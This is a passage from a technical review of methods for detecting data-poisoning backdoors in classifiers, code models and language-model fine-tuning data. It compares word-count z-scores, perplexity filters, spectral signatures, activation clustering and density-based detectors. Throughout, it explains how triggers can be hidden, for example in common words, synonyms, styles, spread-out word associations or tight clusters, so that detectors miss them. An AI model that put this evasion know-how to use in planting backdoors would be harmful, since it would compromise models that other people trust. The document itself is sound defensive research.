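Dirty-label poisoning was harder to find because it needed far fewer samples. With about 17 relabelled reviews, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked only 639th among the candidate words. With twice as many, it ranked 149th. An inspector who tested the 100 highest-ranked words would have missed it both times. With about seven relabelled reviews, the trigger's score was close to average, although the attack still worked about 40% of the time.

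### Allowing for how often a word appears

The log-likelihood ratio takes no account of sample size. A word with nine positive uses and one negative use gets the same score as a word with 54 and six, although the second case is much stronger evidence. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used a *z-score* that corrects for this. Write *p* for the label's share of the whole dataset and *p̂* for its share among the *n* samples that contain the word. Then

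$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}.$$

In a dataset with two equally common labels, the first word has a z-score of 2.5 and the second has one of 6.2.

The formula also shows why common words make better hiding places. Suppose *m* clean samples contain a word, half of them under each label, and an attacker adds it to *k* samples with the target label. The z-score is then approximately

$$z \approx \frac{k}{\sqrt{m+k}}.$$

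An inspector who tests 10,000 words and accepts a 5% risk of at least one false alarm needs a z-score of about 4.4 to flag a word. Reaching that score takes about 27 poisoned samples if ten clean samples contain the trigger word, and about 150 if 1,000 clean samples do.

In practice the threshold has to be much higher, because real words are rarely split evenly between labels. He et al. flagged only words whose z-scores were at least 18 standard deviations from the average z-score. They then deleted the samples that contained a flagged word and had the suspicious label.

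They tested the filter on four datasets with about 12,000 to 108,000 samples, and poisoned 20% of each. When the triggers were rare nonsense words, the filter caught all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of the clean ones. It also worked against common trigger words, reducing the attack success rate on a larger version of SST-2 from 99.1% to 9.2%. But that dataset contained more than 13,000 poisoned samples, enough to make almost any word stand out, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter would detect common trigger words if only 1% of the samples were poisoned.

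### Words that do not fit their sentence

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, combined label counts with another clue, which is that an inserted word often doesn't fit its surroundings. They used ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text. Their method has four steps:

1. ELECTRA picks the most out-of-place word in each training sample.
2. For each of these words, the inspector counts how often ELECTRA picked it under each label and keeps the highest count.
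3. The inspector flags the word if this count is higher than the number of samples an attacker would need to poison for a 90% success rate.
4. The inspector deletes the samples in which ELECTRA picked a flagged word. For other samples that contain the word, the inspector runs the poisoned model with and without it and deletes those for which the answer changes.

Li and colleagues derived the threshold in the third step from their trial attacks. As a percentage of the dataset, it is about 0.15 plus 0.092 times the percentage of samples that contain the word. In a set of 42,500 film reviews, ELECTRA picked the trigger "director" 393 times under one label, well above the word's threshold of 282. It picked "the" 713 times, but the threshold for such a common word was 3,679.

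Li and colleagues poisoned three sets of reviews with five trigger words each, at 1% per word. They chose words of medium frequency because they expected these to be the hardest to find. BFClass identified every trigger without flagging any other word, and removed 95.0% to 96.9% of the poisoned samples. On the film reviews, it also removed about 98 of 40,375 clean samples, a false positive rate of 0.24%. The attack success rate on these reviews fell from 94.9% to 16.2%, about the same as for a model trained only on the clean samples.

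These are very good results for a narrow task. All the triggers were single words, the labels were wrong, and the threshold assumes an attacker who wants at least 90% success.

A *perplexity filter* flags words that fit poorly with the surrounding text, without using labels. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. ONION, a well-known filter of this kind, removes each word in turn and flags those whose removal greatly lowers the text's perplexity.

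Tests of ONION have produced conflicting results. Li and colleagues applied it to the inputs of a trained model, which cut the attack success rate on SST-2 from 92.2% to 19.4% but also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 91.4% to 85.2%. In a study by He and colleagues, which used ONION to clean poisoned data, attacks on SST-2 still succeeded 98.1% of the time on average. It failed even against rare nonsense words, which should be the easiest case. Researchers still use ONION as a baseline for instruction-tuned models, as in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026).

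### When no single word is the trigger

An attack can also make many ordinary words slightly more typical of the target label. Suppose 100 clean samples contain a certain word, split evenly between two labels. Adding it to 50 more samples with the target label gives the word a z-score of about 4.1. If the attacker spreads the same 50 additions over ten such words, each has a z-score of only about 0.5.

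In *BITE*, Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022) tested an attack of this kind on SST-2 with 5% of the data poisoned and all labels correct. As a defence, they deleted every word with a z-score above 3 from the training text, which lowered the attack success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7% and reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Another defence, ONION, lowered the success rate to 60.3%.

The trigger can also be a writing style or a grammatical pattern. Yan and colleagues tried an attack that rewrites reviews in the style of the Bible. Deleting words with high z-scores reduced its success rate from 31.5% to 27.9%, because a style affects many words slightly. The same defence worked better against an attack that rewrites each review to fit one grammatical pattern, reducing its success rate from 49.9% to 33.9%.

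Word counts can pick up some of these grammatical triggers because certain words are more common in sentences that follow the pattern. In He and colleagues' examples, the rewritten sentences begin with "if" or "when". They also tried counting grammatical structures directly. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of phrases, and the inspector counts the paths from the top of the tree to each part of speech, then calculates a z-score for each path as if it were a word.

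Attacks that replace words with synonyms are harder to detect with word counts. *SEEP*, a later study by largely the same group (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), tested one such attack and proposed a different detector. The detector first selects the 1% of samples whose labels the model predicts with the highest confidence during training. It then adds samples with similar features until the new ones no longer resemble the first group.

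The table shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, both in percent, with 20% of the data poisoned. OLID contains social media posts labelled as offensive or not, AG News contains news items sorted by topic, and QNLI pairs questions with possible answers.

| Trigger and detector | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, word counts | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 3.6 | 100 / 0.0 |
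| Inserted sentence, word counts | 100 / 24.6 | 100 / 3.9 | 100 / 5.5 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Grammatical pattern, word counts | 98.8 / 26.5 | 98.8 / 1.1 | 74.1 / 12.1 | 99.5 / 2.9 |
| Grammatical pattern, grammar counts | 99.5 / 25.0 | 96.1 / 24.1 | 92.0 / 7.3 | 89.4 / 10.0 |
| Synonyms, word counts | 18.5 / 13.6 | 54.3 / 1.1 | 64.3 / 20.1 | 75.7 / 18.6 |
| Synonyms, SEEP | 90.5 / 5.7 | 93.7 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 10.6 | 99.8 / 0.5 |

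Grammar counts clearly outperformed word counts only on AG News, and on OLID they wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the clean posts. When He and colleagues used both in sequence, the false positive rate reached 37.6% in the worst case. SEEP did much better against synonyms, but it requires a model trained on the poisoned data.

Even a filter with a high true positive rate can leave enough poisoned samples for the backdoor to work. On AG News, the combined filter caught 92.8% of the samples with the grammatical trigger. The samples it missed made up about 2% of the filtered data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

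Counting longer phrases doesn't work against every attack either. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words, they missed the rare-word attack on SST-2 completely. A word inserted at random positions has different neighbours each time, so no pair becomes common. But an inserted sentence produces the same pairs everywhere, and pair counts worked about as well as word counts against that kind of attack.

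### Measuring a word's influence

Some triggers are ordinary words in their field, such as "fever" in medical text. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) measure each word's influence on a model instead of counting it. They train a small temporary model on part of the suspect data, remove one word at a time from each sample of the target class, and measure how much the model's score for that class falls. They average each word's drop over the samples that contain it and flag the words with the highest averages.

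Afane and colleagues report that this method detects both older kinds of trigger and ones that fit their context, and adds 19% to 32% to the training time. Its weakness is that the threshold is a percentile, so some words are always above it, even in a clean dataset. At the 99th percentile, the method flags 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 and deletes every target-class sample that contains one. Many of these words would be real evidence for the label, such as "wonderful" in a positive review.

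### Recent tests on fine-tuning data

The perplexity filter caught few poisoned samples in a recent test on newer models. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data in three fine-tuning sets for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Their triggers were an unusual format for answer options, posts about AI, and harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses. A filter based on the language model GPT-2, with a false positive rate of at most 5%, caught 2.8% of the poisoned samples in the first set and none in the other two.

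The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Among the social media posts, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned samples and 233 for clean ones. The AUC values were 0.41, 0.10 and 0.08, all below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Flagging the most predictable texts instead would raise these to 0.59, 0.90 and 0.92, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this might help. But an inspector wouldn't know in advance whether poisoned text would be more or less predictable than clean text, and checking for both means more false alarms or a stricter threshold at each end.

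Wu and colleagues did not test word counts. These might have worked on the posts about AI, because the attackers labeled all the poisoned ones "negative", which would strongly associate the word "AI" with that label. The inspector would still have to decide whether the association came from an attack or from what people think of AI.

Rewriting the data is an alternative to searching for strange words. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions. The rare trigger words disappeared, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of samples. But the answer format survived every time, and the topic of AI survived in at least 99.6% of samples. Paraphrasing also alters every clean sample, though it deletes none.

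Other existing filters have also missed most of the poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried various anomaly detectors and data filters on a fine-tuning set of 5,040 clean records and 100 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the model reveal other people's training data and did not use a secret trigger, but the inspector's task is similar. The best method, an anomaly detector called CVDD, had an F1 score of 0.378. If precision and recall were equal, it would have caught about 38 of the 100 poisoned records and wrongly flagged about 62 clean ones.

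A simple phrase count might have done better here. Many of the poisoned records began with "Please provide a question about", followed by a topic. Dozens of identical openings should be easy to notice in a set of maths and coding problems, unless ordinary users make the same request.

A language model can also read the data and judge which samples look suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 samples and listed suspicious themes, then removed samples that matched them. In a second version, it received a full description of the attack, including its target and examples, which is far more information than a real inspector would have. The poison could still survive this filtering.

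Text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, has no labels, so an inspector can't count how often a phrase appears with each one. The inspector would instead have to look for phrases that are followed by unusually similar text. In experiments, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor, and a rare phrase repeated a few hundred times could stand out. But the number of possible phrases is enormous, and web text is full of innocent repetition, such as cookie notices, licences and quotations.

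## How do poisoned samples stand out in a trained model's features?

An inspector can find a trigger by counting only if they count the right pixels, positions or words. Training a model on the suspect data replaces much of this search, because poisoned samples often lie close together in the model's features and away from the clean samples of their class, even when nothing in the raw data looks unusual.

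### Why training amplifies a faint trigger

The white square takes up only 27 of a picture's 3,072 numbers, but a network condenses those numbers into far fewer features, often a few hundred. Training favours features that help predict the label, so it tends to increase the square's influence on the features and reduce that of most other differences between pictures, such as brightness.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this reasoning to explain why their detector worked on features but not on images. They could not find the poison by applying the same calculation to raw images, even though they had turned off the random flips and shifts that usually move a trigger around during training.

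*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) proves the effect for linear regression, where it is easiest to prove. The paper starts with random inputs and labels of −1 and +1 that are unrelated to the inputs. It then adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some of the samples labelled −1 and changes those labels to +1. A weak trigger in a few samples hardly changes how the raw inputs vary. But in a large dataset, the trained model responds to a fixed pattern only to the extent that the pattern overlaps with the trigger, and the response grows with the share of poisoned samples.

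This is an extreme case, because the trigger is the only thing the model can learn. In a real network, the trigger competes with genuine features of the class. Clean-label poison in particular does little to make the network learn the trigger, because a real aeroplane is recognisable without the square in the corner.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, whose failed attempt to cluster raw images came up earlier, had much more success with features. They reasoned that a poisoned model assigns a real aeroplane and a dog with a white square to the same class for different reasons, and that the features should reflect this. Their method, activation clustering, has five steps:

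1. The inspector trains a network on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for every training sample. On MNIST, this layer alone worked better than several layers together.
2. The inspector sorts the samples by label and examines one class at a time.
3. An algorithm reduces each sample's features to a few numbers, because distances become less informative when there are very many features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals.
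4. A second algorithm, k-means, divides the class into two groups. It places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats.
5. The inspector decides whether the smaller group is poison.

The last step, deciding whether either group is poisoned, is the hardest because k-means returns two groups even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest three ways to decide.

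The quickest way to spot a poisoned class is to split its samples into two groups with k-means and compare the groups' sizes. In one set of experiments, k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different group from the clean ones, while clean classes split roughly in half. A group with 9% of the class would therefore be suspicious, but one with 48% would not. This check requires the inspector to assume in advance that an attacker can't have poisoned more than a certain share of a class.

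The inspector can also measure how well two groups describe the class. Write *a* for a sample's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* for its average distance to the other group. The sample's *silhouette score* is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average is near 1 when the groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Based on three datasets, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend that an inspector without clean data treat a class as poisoned if its average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

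The option that needs the most compute is to train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If the samples are clean, the new model should give most of them their original label. If they are dogs with a white square, it should classify them as dogs. This test can't expose clean-label poison, because a poisoned aeroplane is already labelled as an aeroplane and the new model will classify it as one.

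The method also worked on text. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The features of the negative class then formed two visible groups, while those of the positive class formed one.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction in the features instead of two groups. They first train a network on the suspect data. Then they do the following for each class:

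1. Average the features of all samples in the class and subtract this average from each sample.
2. Find the direction along which these centred features vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one row per sample.
3. Score each sample by its squared distance from the average along this direction.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

Finally, they train a new network on the remaining data. If *r* is a sample's list of features, *r̄* the class average and *v* the top direction, the score is

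$$\tau = \big((r-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Suppose 9.1% of a class is poisoned and the poisoned samples lie 10 units from the clean ones along *v*. The class average is then about 0.9 units from the clean samples and 9.1 units from the poisoned ones. If the clean spread is one unit, a typical clean sample scores around 1 or 2, and a typical poisoned sample scores above 80.

The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and removes 1.5 times that number from every class. In the running example, even an inspector who correctly guessed that 500 pictures were poisoned would remove 750 from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 pictures would be clean, a false positive rate of at least 14%.

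### How far apart the groups must be

The method works only if the poisoned samples create the direction along which the class's features vary most. Whether they do depends on how many there are and how far they lie from the clean ones.

Write *e* for the within-class poisoning rate, *μ*<sub>D</sub> and *μ*<sub>W</sub> for the average features of clean and poisoned samples, and Δ = *μ*<sub>D</sub> − *μ*<sub>W</sub> for the gap between them. The average of the whole class is

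$$\mu_F = (1-e)\mu_D + e\mu_W.$$

The clean average is therefore *e*Δ away from the class average, and the poisoned average is (1 − *e*)Δ away on the other side. The covariance matrix describes how features vary around their average. Write Σ<sub>D</sub> and Σ<sub>W</sub> for the covariance within each group. Measured around the class average, the clean samples contribute Σ<sub>D</sub> + *e*²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned samples Σ<sub>W</sub> + (1 − *e*)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by their shares gives

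$$\Sigma_F = (1-e)\Sigma_D + e\Sigma_W + \big[(1-e)e^2 + e(1-e)^2\big]\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The bracket simplifies to *e*(1 − *e*), so

$$\Sigma_F = (1-e)\Sigma_D + e\Sigma_W + e(1-e)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The poison adds variance of *e*(1 − *e*)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. If the gap between the groups stays the same, a tenth as much poison adds roughly a tenth as much variance.

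Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the variance within each group is at most *σ*² in every direction and

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{e}.$$

Some threshold then has fewer than a share *e* of the clean samples above it and fewer than a share *e* of the poisoned samples below it. If 50 of 5,000 samples are poisoned, the inspector would catch all 50 but might also flag up to 49 clean ones.

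That result assumes unlimited samples. In a version for finite datasets, the constant is 10 instead of 6, and the class needs enough samples for its number of features. The table shows the gaps required when *σ* is 1. The last two columns are rough calculations from the covariance formula. One gives the gap at which the poison adds as much variance as the clean samples have in their widest direction. The other gives the gap at which k-means reduces distances more by separating the poison than by cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean samples in half.

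| Within-class poisoning rate | Gap in the proof | Gap in the finite version | Poison matches the widest clean direction | K-means separates the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 31.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 77 | 100 | 31.6 | 25.2 |

The proof requires much more than the rough calculations because it has to cover features with any distribution, including ones with many extreme values. Tran and colleagues also say they did not try to find the smallest possible constant.

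The formula also shows why the calculation fails on raw images. With the illustrative pixel values used earlier, adding a white square moves an image by a squared distance of 27 × 0.53², or 7.6. With 9.1% of the class poisoned, this adds a variance of 0.63. The total variance of the images is 192. If a quarter of that comes from differences in overall brightness, brightness has a variance of 48, more than 70 times what the square adds, and the method would remove the brightest and darkest aeroplanes.

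### The original experiments

Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10. Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, in varying colours and positions. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, so the mislabelled images made up 4.8% or 9.1% of the class.

With 500 poisoned images, the removal step left at most seven behind. In 13 of the 18 published runs with 250 poisoned images, it left at most one, and in the other five it left between 7 and 57. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistake. Even the run with 57 remaining images ended with a success rate of 2%, so the inspector did not have to find every poisoned image.

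The five runs that left more images behind also had weak backdoors. Their attack success rates before removal were between 74.2% and 89.8%, while 12 of the other 13 runs had rates above 95%. Apparently, the network had not learned the trigger well enough to separate all the poisoned images.

In the published statistics, adding 500 aeroplanes labelled "bird" moved the average features of that class by 6.19. The poison was 9.1% of the class, so the gap between the poisoned and clean averages must have been about 68, or 4.0 times the spread of the clean birds along their widest direction. For cars labelled "cat", the gap was 5.6 times the spread. The separation condition in the proof requires 8.1 times the spread at this poisoning rate. The method worked on both attacks although neither met the condition, so poison can be detected even when the gap is smaller than the proof requires.

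These conditions favoured the inspector. The target class contained many poisoned images, all mislabelled, and Tran and colleagues knew how many there were when they chose how many to remove.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures fail most simply when clean samples vary more in some other direction than the poison does. Suppose the features of clean aeroplanes have a standard deviation of 10 in a direction related to lighting and 1 in another direction. An attacker poisons 1% of the class, and the poisoned samples lie 20 units away in the second direction. This raises the variance there from 1 to about 5, but the variance due to lighting is 100, so the method scores the pictures by their lighting, even though the poisoned samples are 20 standard deviations from the clean ones in the second direction.

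Hayase, Kong and colleagues designed SPECTRE to correct for this. It rescales, or *whitens*, the features so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, lighting then has a variance of 1 and the direction with the poison has a variance of about 5, so the poison stands out.

The inspector doesn't know which samples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would also shrink the poisoned direction, leaving a variance of 1 in every direction. SPECTRE therefore estimates the covariance of the clean samples using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme samples. It then scores samples along several directions at once.

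According to *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023), SCAn treats each sample's features as the sum of a class identity and a variation around it. In face recognition, the identity would be the person, and the variation would include pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class and estimates it from clean samples of more than one class. It then tests whether one identity or two fit each class's features better. If two fit better, it splits the class and flags the smaller group.

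This gives the inspector a decision about each class as well as a list of suspicious samples. But the test depends on a poisoned class looking different from the others. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried an attack on CIFAR-10 that makes every class a target. SCAn found none of the poisoned samples, while activation clustering found 97.8% of them without a false alarm. SCAn also has trouble with triggers that differ from image to image, because the poisoned samples then vary differently from clean ones.

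Beatrix detects poisoned samples by how their features occur together. A poisoned sample might have normal values for each feature but an unusual combination. For example, if two features both range from 0 to 10 and usually rise together, a sample with values of 9 and 1 is unusual even though each value is normal on its own. To capture such relations, Beatrix multiplies features with each other, collects the products in a table called a Gram matrix, and measures how far each sample deviates from the clean samples of its class.

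The number of pairwise products grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A network with 128 features has 8,256 different pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, and one with 9,216 features has more than 42 million. Guo and colleagues found that Beatrix worked well on a digit classifier with 128 features but had an average AUC of only 0.519 on a clothing classifier with 9,216. They attribute the difference to the number of features, although the two tests also used different data and triggers. SCAn also has trouble with large numbers of features. Guo and colleagues left it out of the clothing test because it needed more than seven days to inspect the training set.

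### Clusters of any size

Activation clustering assumes that a poisoned class consists of two groups and that the smaller one is the poison. When Guo and colleagues poisoned 55% of a class of handwritten digits, making the poison the larger group, the method's AUC fell to 0.001. It still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it flagged the clean samples as poisoned.

Their own method, CCA-UD, finds groups by density. It reduces the features to two dimensions and applies an algorithm called DBSCAN, which looks for points with at least 20 points within a set distance, counting the point itself. It joins overlapping neighbourhoods into a cluster and treats stray points as outliers. The inspector does not have to choose the number of clusters, and they can have very different sizes. (Local-density detectors work without clusters and compare how crowded the surroundings of each sample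 are.)

Guo and colleagues then test each cluster's effect on the model. They subtract the average features of some trusted samples from the average features of a cluster in the same class. If the cluster is poisoned, the difference should consist mainly of the trigger's effect. They add this difference to the features of clean samples from other classes and classify the results with the last part of the network. For example, a cluster in the aeroplane class is probably poisoned if adding its difference makes the network classify most dogs, trucks and ships as aeroplanes.

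This test also works for clean-label poison, and it doesn't depend on which group is smaller. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of clean samples, CCA-UD detected 98.3% of the poisoned samples in an attack on digit images with a small square as the trigger, 96.5% in an attack on traffic signs and all of them in a clean-label attack on clothing images. These figures are averages over many poisoning rates, including high ones. Unlike activation clustering, CCA-UD needs a clean reference set for every class.

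Another way to judge a cluster is to blur its images and see whether the model's answers change. Guo and colleagues found that this works well when the trigger is a small square, which blurring removes, but fails when the trigger is a gradual change in brightness across the image, which remains after blurring.

### Spectral signatures for code

Programming models are an obvious target for poisoning because they learn from public code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that summarise Python functions. The poisoned examples all had the same false summary, which described the function as loading safely from the disk. The triggers were either code that did nothing, which could be fixed or varied, or variable names adapted to each function.

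Earlier studies of code usually scored samples on the ten directions along which their features varied most, then removed 1.5 times as many samples as they expected to be poisoned. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 combinations for each of nine attacks, and found a better combination for six of the attacks. In the most extreme case, the attack succeeded every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time after cleaning with the best ones. Another attack had a 99% success rate even with the best settings.

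The best number of directions depended on the amount of poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the detector used one to three directions, but only 10.8% of the time when it used ten or more. The covariance formula may explain this result, because a small amount of poison adds too little variance to create the direction of greatest variance but may still create the fifth or the twentieth. At rates of 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

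Le and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the results, which an inspector can't do. They suggest guessing the poisoning rate from how much better a model scores on the suspect test data than in published results. This would work only if the test data were also poisoned.

They also found that the true positive rate poorly predicted how much cleaning reduced attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. A detector that catches 90% of the poison leaves about 0.1% of the dataset poisoned if the original rate was 1%, but about 1% if it was 10%. The share of clean samples in the remaining data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. But calculating it requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so it is useful for research but not for choosing settings on real data.

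### Clustering by what drives the prediction

An inspector can't tell from the features what the trigger is. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) addressed this for a network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. They calculated how much each input value contributed to each prediction, which can be done exactly because their type of network acts as a linear model for any single input. They then grouped records by these contributions, rather than by the output of a hidden layer, and looked for the inputs that differed most between the groups.

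In one experiment, the trigger was a maximum time-to-live value of 66, set in 1% of the records. This field normally had values from 62 to 64. Among the records that the network classified as harmless, the method found a separate cluster of 3,233, all with the value 66. Only three records with that value ended up in the main cluster. When the trigger consisted of two fields, the method put 3,143 triggered records in the separate cluster and missed 430.

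An inspector could have found this trigger without a model by tabulating the values, because thousands of records contained a number that never occurred in clean data. The method would be more useful for a trigger made of common values, but Høyheim and colleagues did not test one. They used a single dataset of simulated traffic, and they say their method can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or from a genuine correlation between inputs.

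### Weakly learned backdoors

All these methods depend on the model learning the trigger well. Zhang and colleagues compared strong attacks, which poisoned 5% of the data and used a clear trigger, with weak ones, which poisoned 1% and used a fainter trigger. The average AUC of activation clustering and SCAn was about 0.98 on the strong attacks and about 0.7 on the weak ones.

Poisoned samples tend to be easier to detect when the trigger causes a larger change in the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it. Across a range of attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, the size of this change had a correlation of 0.71 with detection AUC, so it accounts for about half of the variation in AUC. An inspector can't calculate the change without knowing the trigger, but can try to train a model that responds more strongly to triggers.

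Zhang and colleagues used *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method normally used to make models more accurate on new data. At each step, it finds the small change to the model's weights that would increase its error the most, then updates the weights to reduce the error at that point. In their tests, this made neurons that responded to the trigger more sensitive to it, and often made other neurons less sensitive. It also increased the variation among clean samples, so they rescaled the features before running a detector.

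On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the changes raised the average true positive rate over ten attacks by 24 percentage points for spectral signatures, 29 for activation clustering, 30 for SPECTRE and 86 for Beatrix. SCAn gained only 3 points because it already did well. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, the share of poisoned samples that spectral signatures found rose from 32.9% to 94.6%, while the false positive rate fell from 4.4% to 1.1%.

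Most of that gain came from the training method. Spectral signatures would have found 90.6% of the poison with the training method alone and 60.4% with the rescaling alone. Beatrix improved so much partly because it started out no better than chance against the blended pattern, flagging 5% of both the poisoned and the clean samples.

When the trigger was a small patch, activation clustering's false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 13.3%. At the higher rate, it wrongly flagged about 6,300 clean pictures, and it found slightly fewer of the poisoned ones than before.

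At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the detectors still found less than 60% of the poisoned samples on average. But these attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time, so the models often hadn't fully learned the backdoor. An inspector may miss poison that does little harm in the model used for inspection, though another model trained on the same data could learn the trigger better.

### Natural subgroups that look like poison

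A class can contain distinct groups without any poisoning. Images of aeroplanes, for example, may show them in the sky or on a runway, and may include both passenger jets and old biplanes. If 9.1% of the images show aeroplanes on a runway, and their features are as far from the rest as those of poisoned samples would be, they add exactly as much variance to the class as the same fraction of poisoned samples would.

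A large subgroup can add as much variance as the poison even if it is much less distinct. A subgroup that makes up 30% of the class adds as much as 1% poison that is 4.6 times as far from the rest of the class. Spectral signatures could then remove hundreds of images from the edges of the natural groups and leave the poison in the data.

Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets". When they added cars with a trigger and labelled them "pets", the method still removed every poisoned image. When they instead labelled triggered pets as cars, it left at most six. The difference between cats and dogs was evidently smaller than the effect of the trigger. But the trigger was strong and there were many poisoned images, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle faint triggers in very mixed classes.

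Silhouette scores can also mislead. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that nobody planted, which arise because a model trained on clean data happens to react strongly to certain patterns. When the researchers added images with such triggers to sets of clean images, activation clustering often gave the mixed sets no higher scores than the clean sets. Some of the highest scores belonged to clean sets. Planted backdoors might be easier to find, since these models had not learned from poisoned data, but the scores show that clean images alone can form well-separated groups.

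Testing whether two clusters differ statistically doesn't solve the problem. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, explain that a clustering algorithm chooses groups to be different, so it can produce large differences even in a uniform population. An ordinary test on the same data then finds a significant difference far too often. One remedy is to repeatedly generate artificial data with a single group, run the whole procedure on it, and see how large a difference arises by chance. This would show whether the subgroup is real, but not whether an attacker created it.

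To decide whether a group of samples is poisoned, an inspector needs evidence about the samples themselves. Looking at the pictures may be enough if the group consists of dogs labelled "aeroplane". For clean-label poison, the test by Guo and colleagues is more informative, since the features that distinguish a runway from the sky shouldn't make the model classify most dogs as aeroplanes. The test could still raise a false alarm if the model relies heavily on the background to recognise a class.

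If the method deletes most of a clean subgroup, such as biplanes, the new model may no longer recognise them, but its overall accuracy will hardly change because there were few of them. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how well a defence works for each subgroup as well as on average.

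## What changes when the share of poisoned samples falls?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for a group of poisoned samples inside a class. If an attacker plants only a few samples, they may not form a group, and the inspector then has to look for isolated samples. But a score that picks out isolated samples can rank a large group of poisoned samples as the most normal part of the dataset.

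### Scores for isolated samples

The simplest measure of isolation is the *k-distance*, the distance from a sample to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the model's features. It has an obvious weakness, which is that some kinds of clean picture are rarer than others and naturally lie further apart. The *simplified local outlier factor*, or SLOF, allows for this by comparing a sample's k-distance with those of its neighbours. Write *d*<sub>k</sub>(*q*) for the k-distance of a sample *q* and *N*<sub>k</sub>(*q*) for its *k* nearest neighbours. Then

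$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A value near 1 means the sample has about as much space around it as its neighbours. A much higher value means it is isolated.

Suppose each sample has a single numeric feature. Five clean samples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one poisoned sample lies at 10. With *k* = 2, the poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its k-distance is 7. Those neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, which gives the poisoned sample a SLOF of (7/2 + 7/1)/2, or 5.25. No clean sample has a k-distance or SLOF above 2.

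Now suppose the attacker adds two more poisoned samples, at 10.1 and 10.2.

| Poisoned samples and *k* | k-distance, clean | k-distance, poisoned | SLOF, clean | SLOF, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, *k* = 2 | 1 to 2 | 7 | 0.75 to 2 | 5.25 |
| Three, *k* = 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.75 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Three, *k* = 4 | 2 to 4 | 7 to 7.2 | 0.58 to 1.42 | 1.51 to 1.56 |

With three poisoned samples and *k* = 2, each poisoned sample has the other two right beside it. Their k-distances are now the lowest in the dataset, so an inspector who removed the most isolated samples would start with clean ones. SLOF also no longer separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

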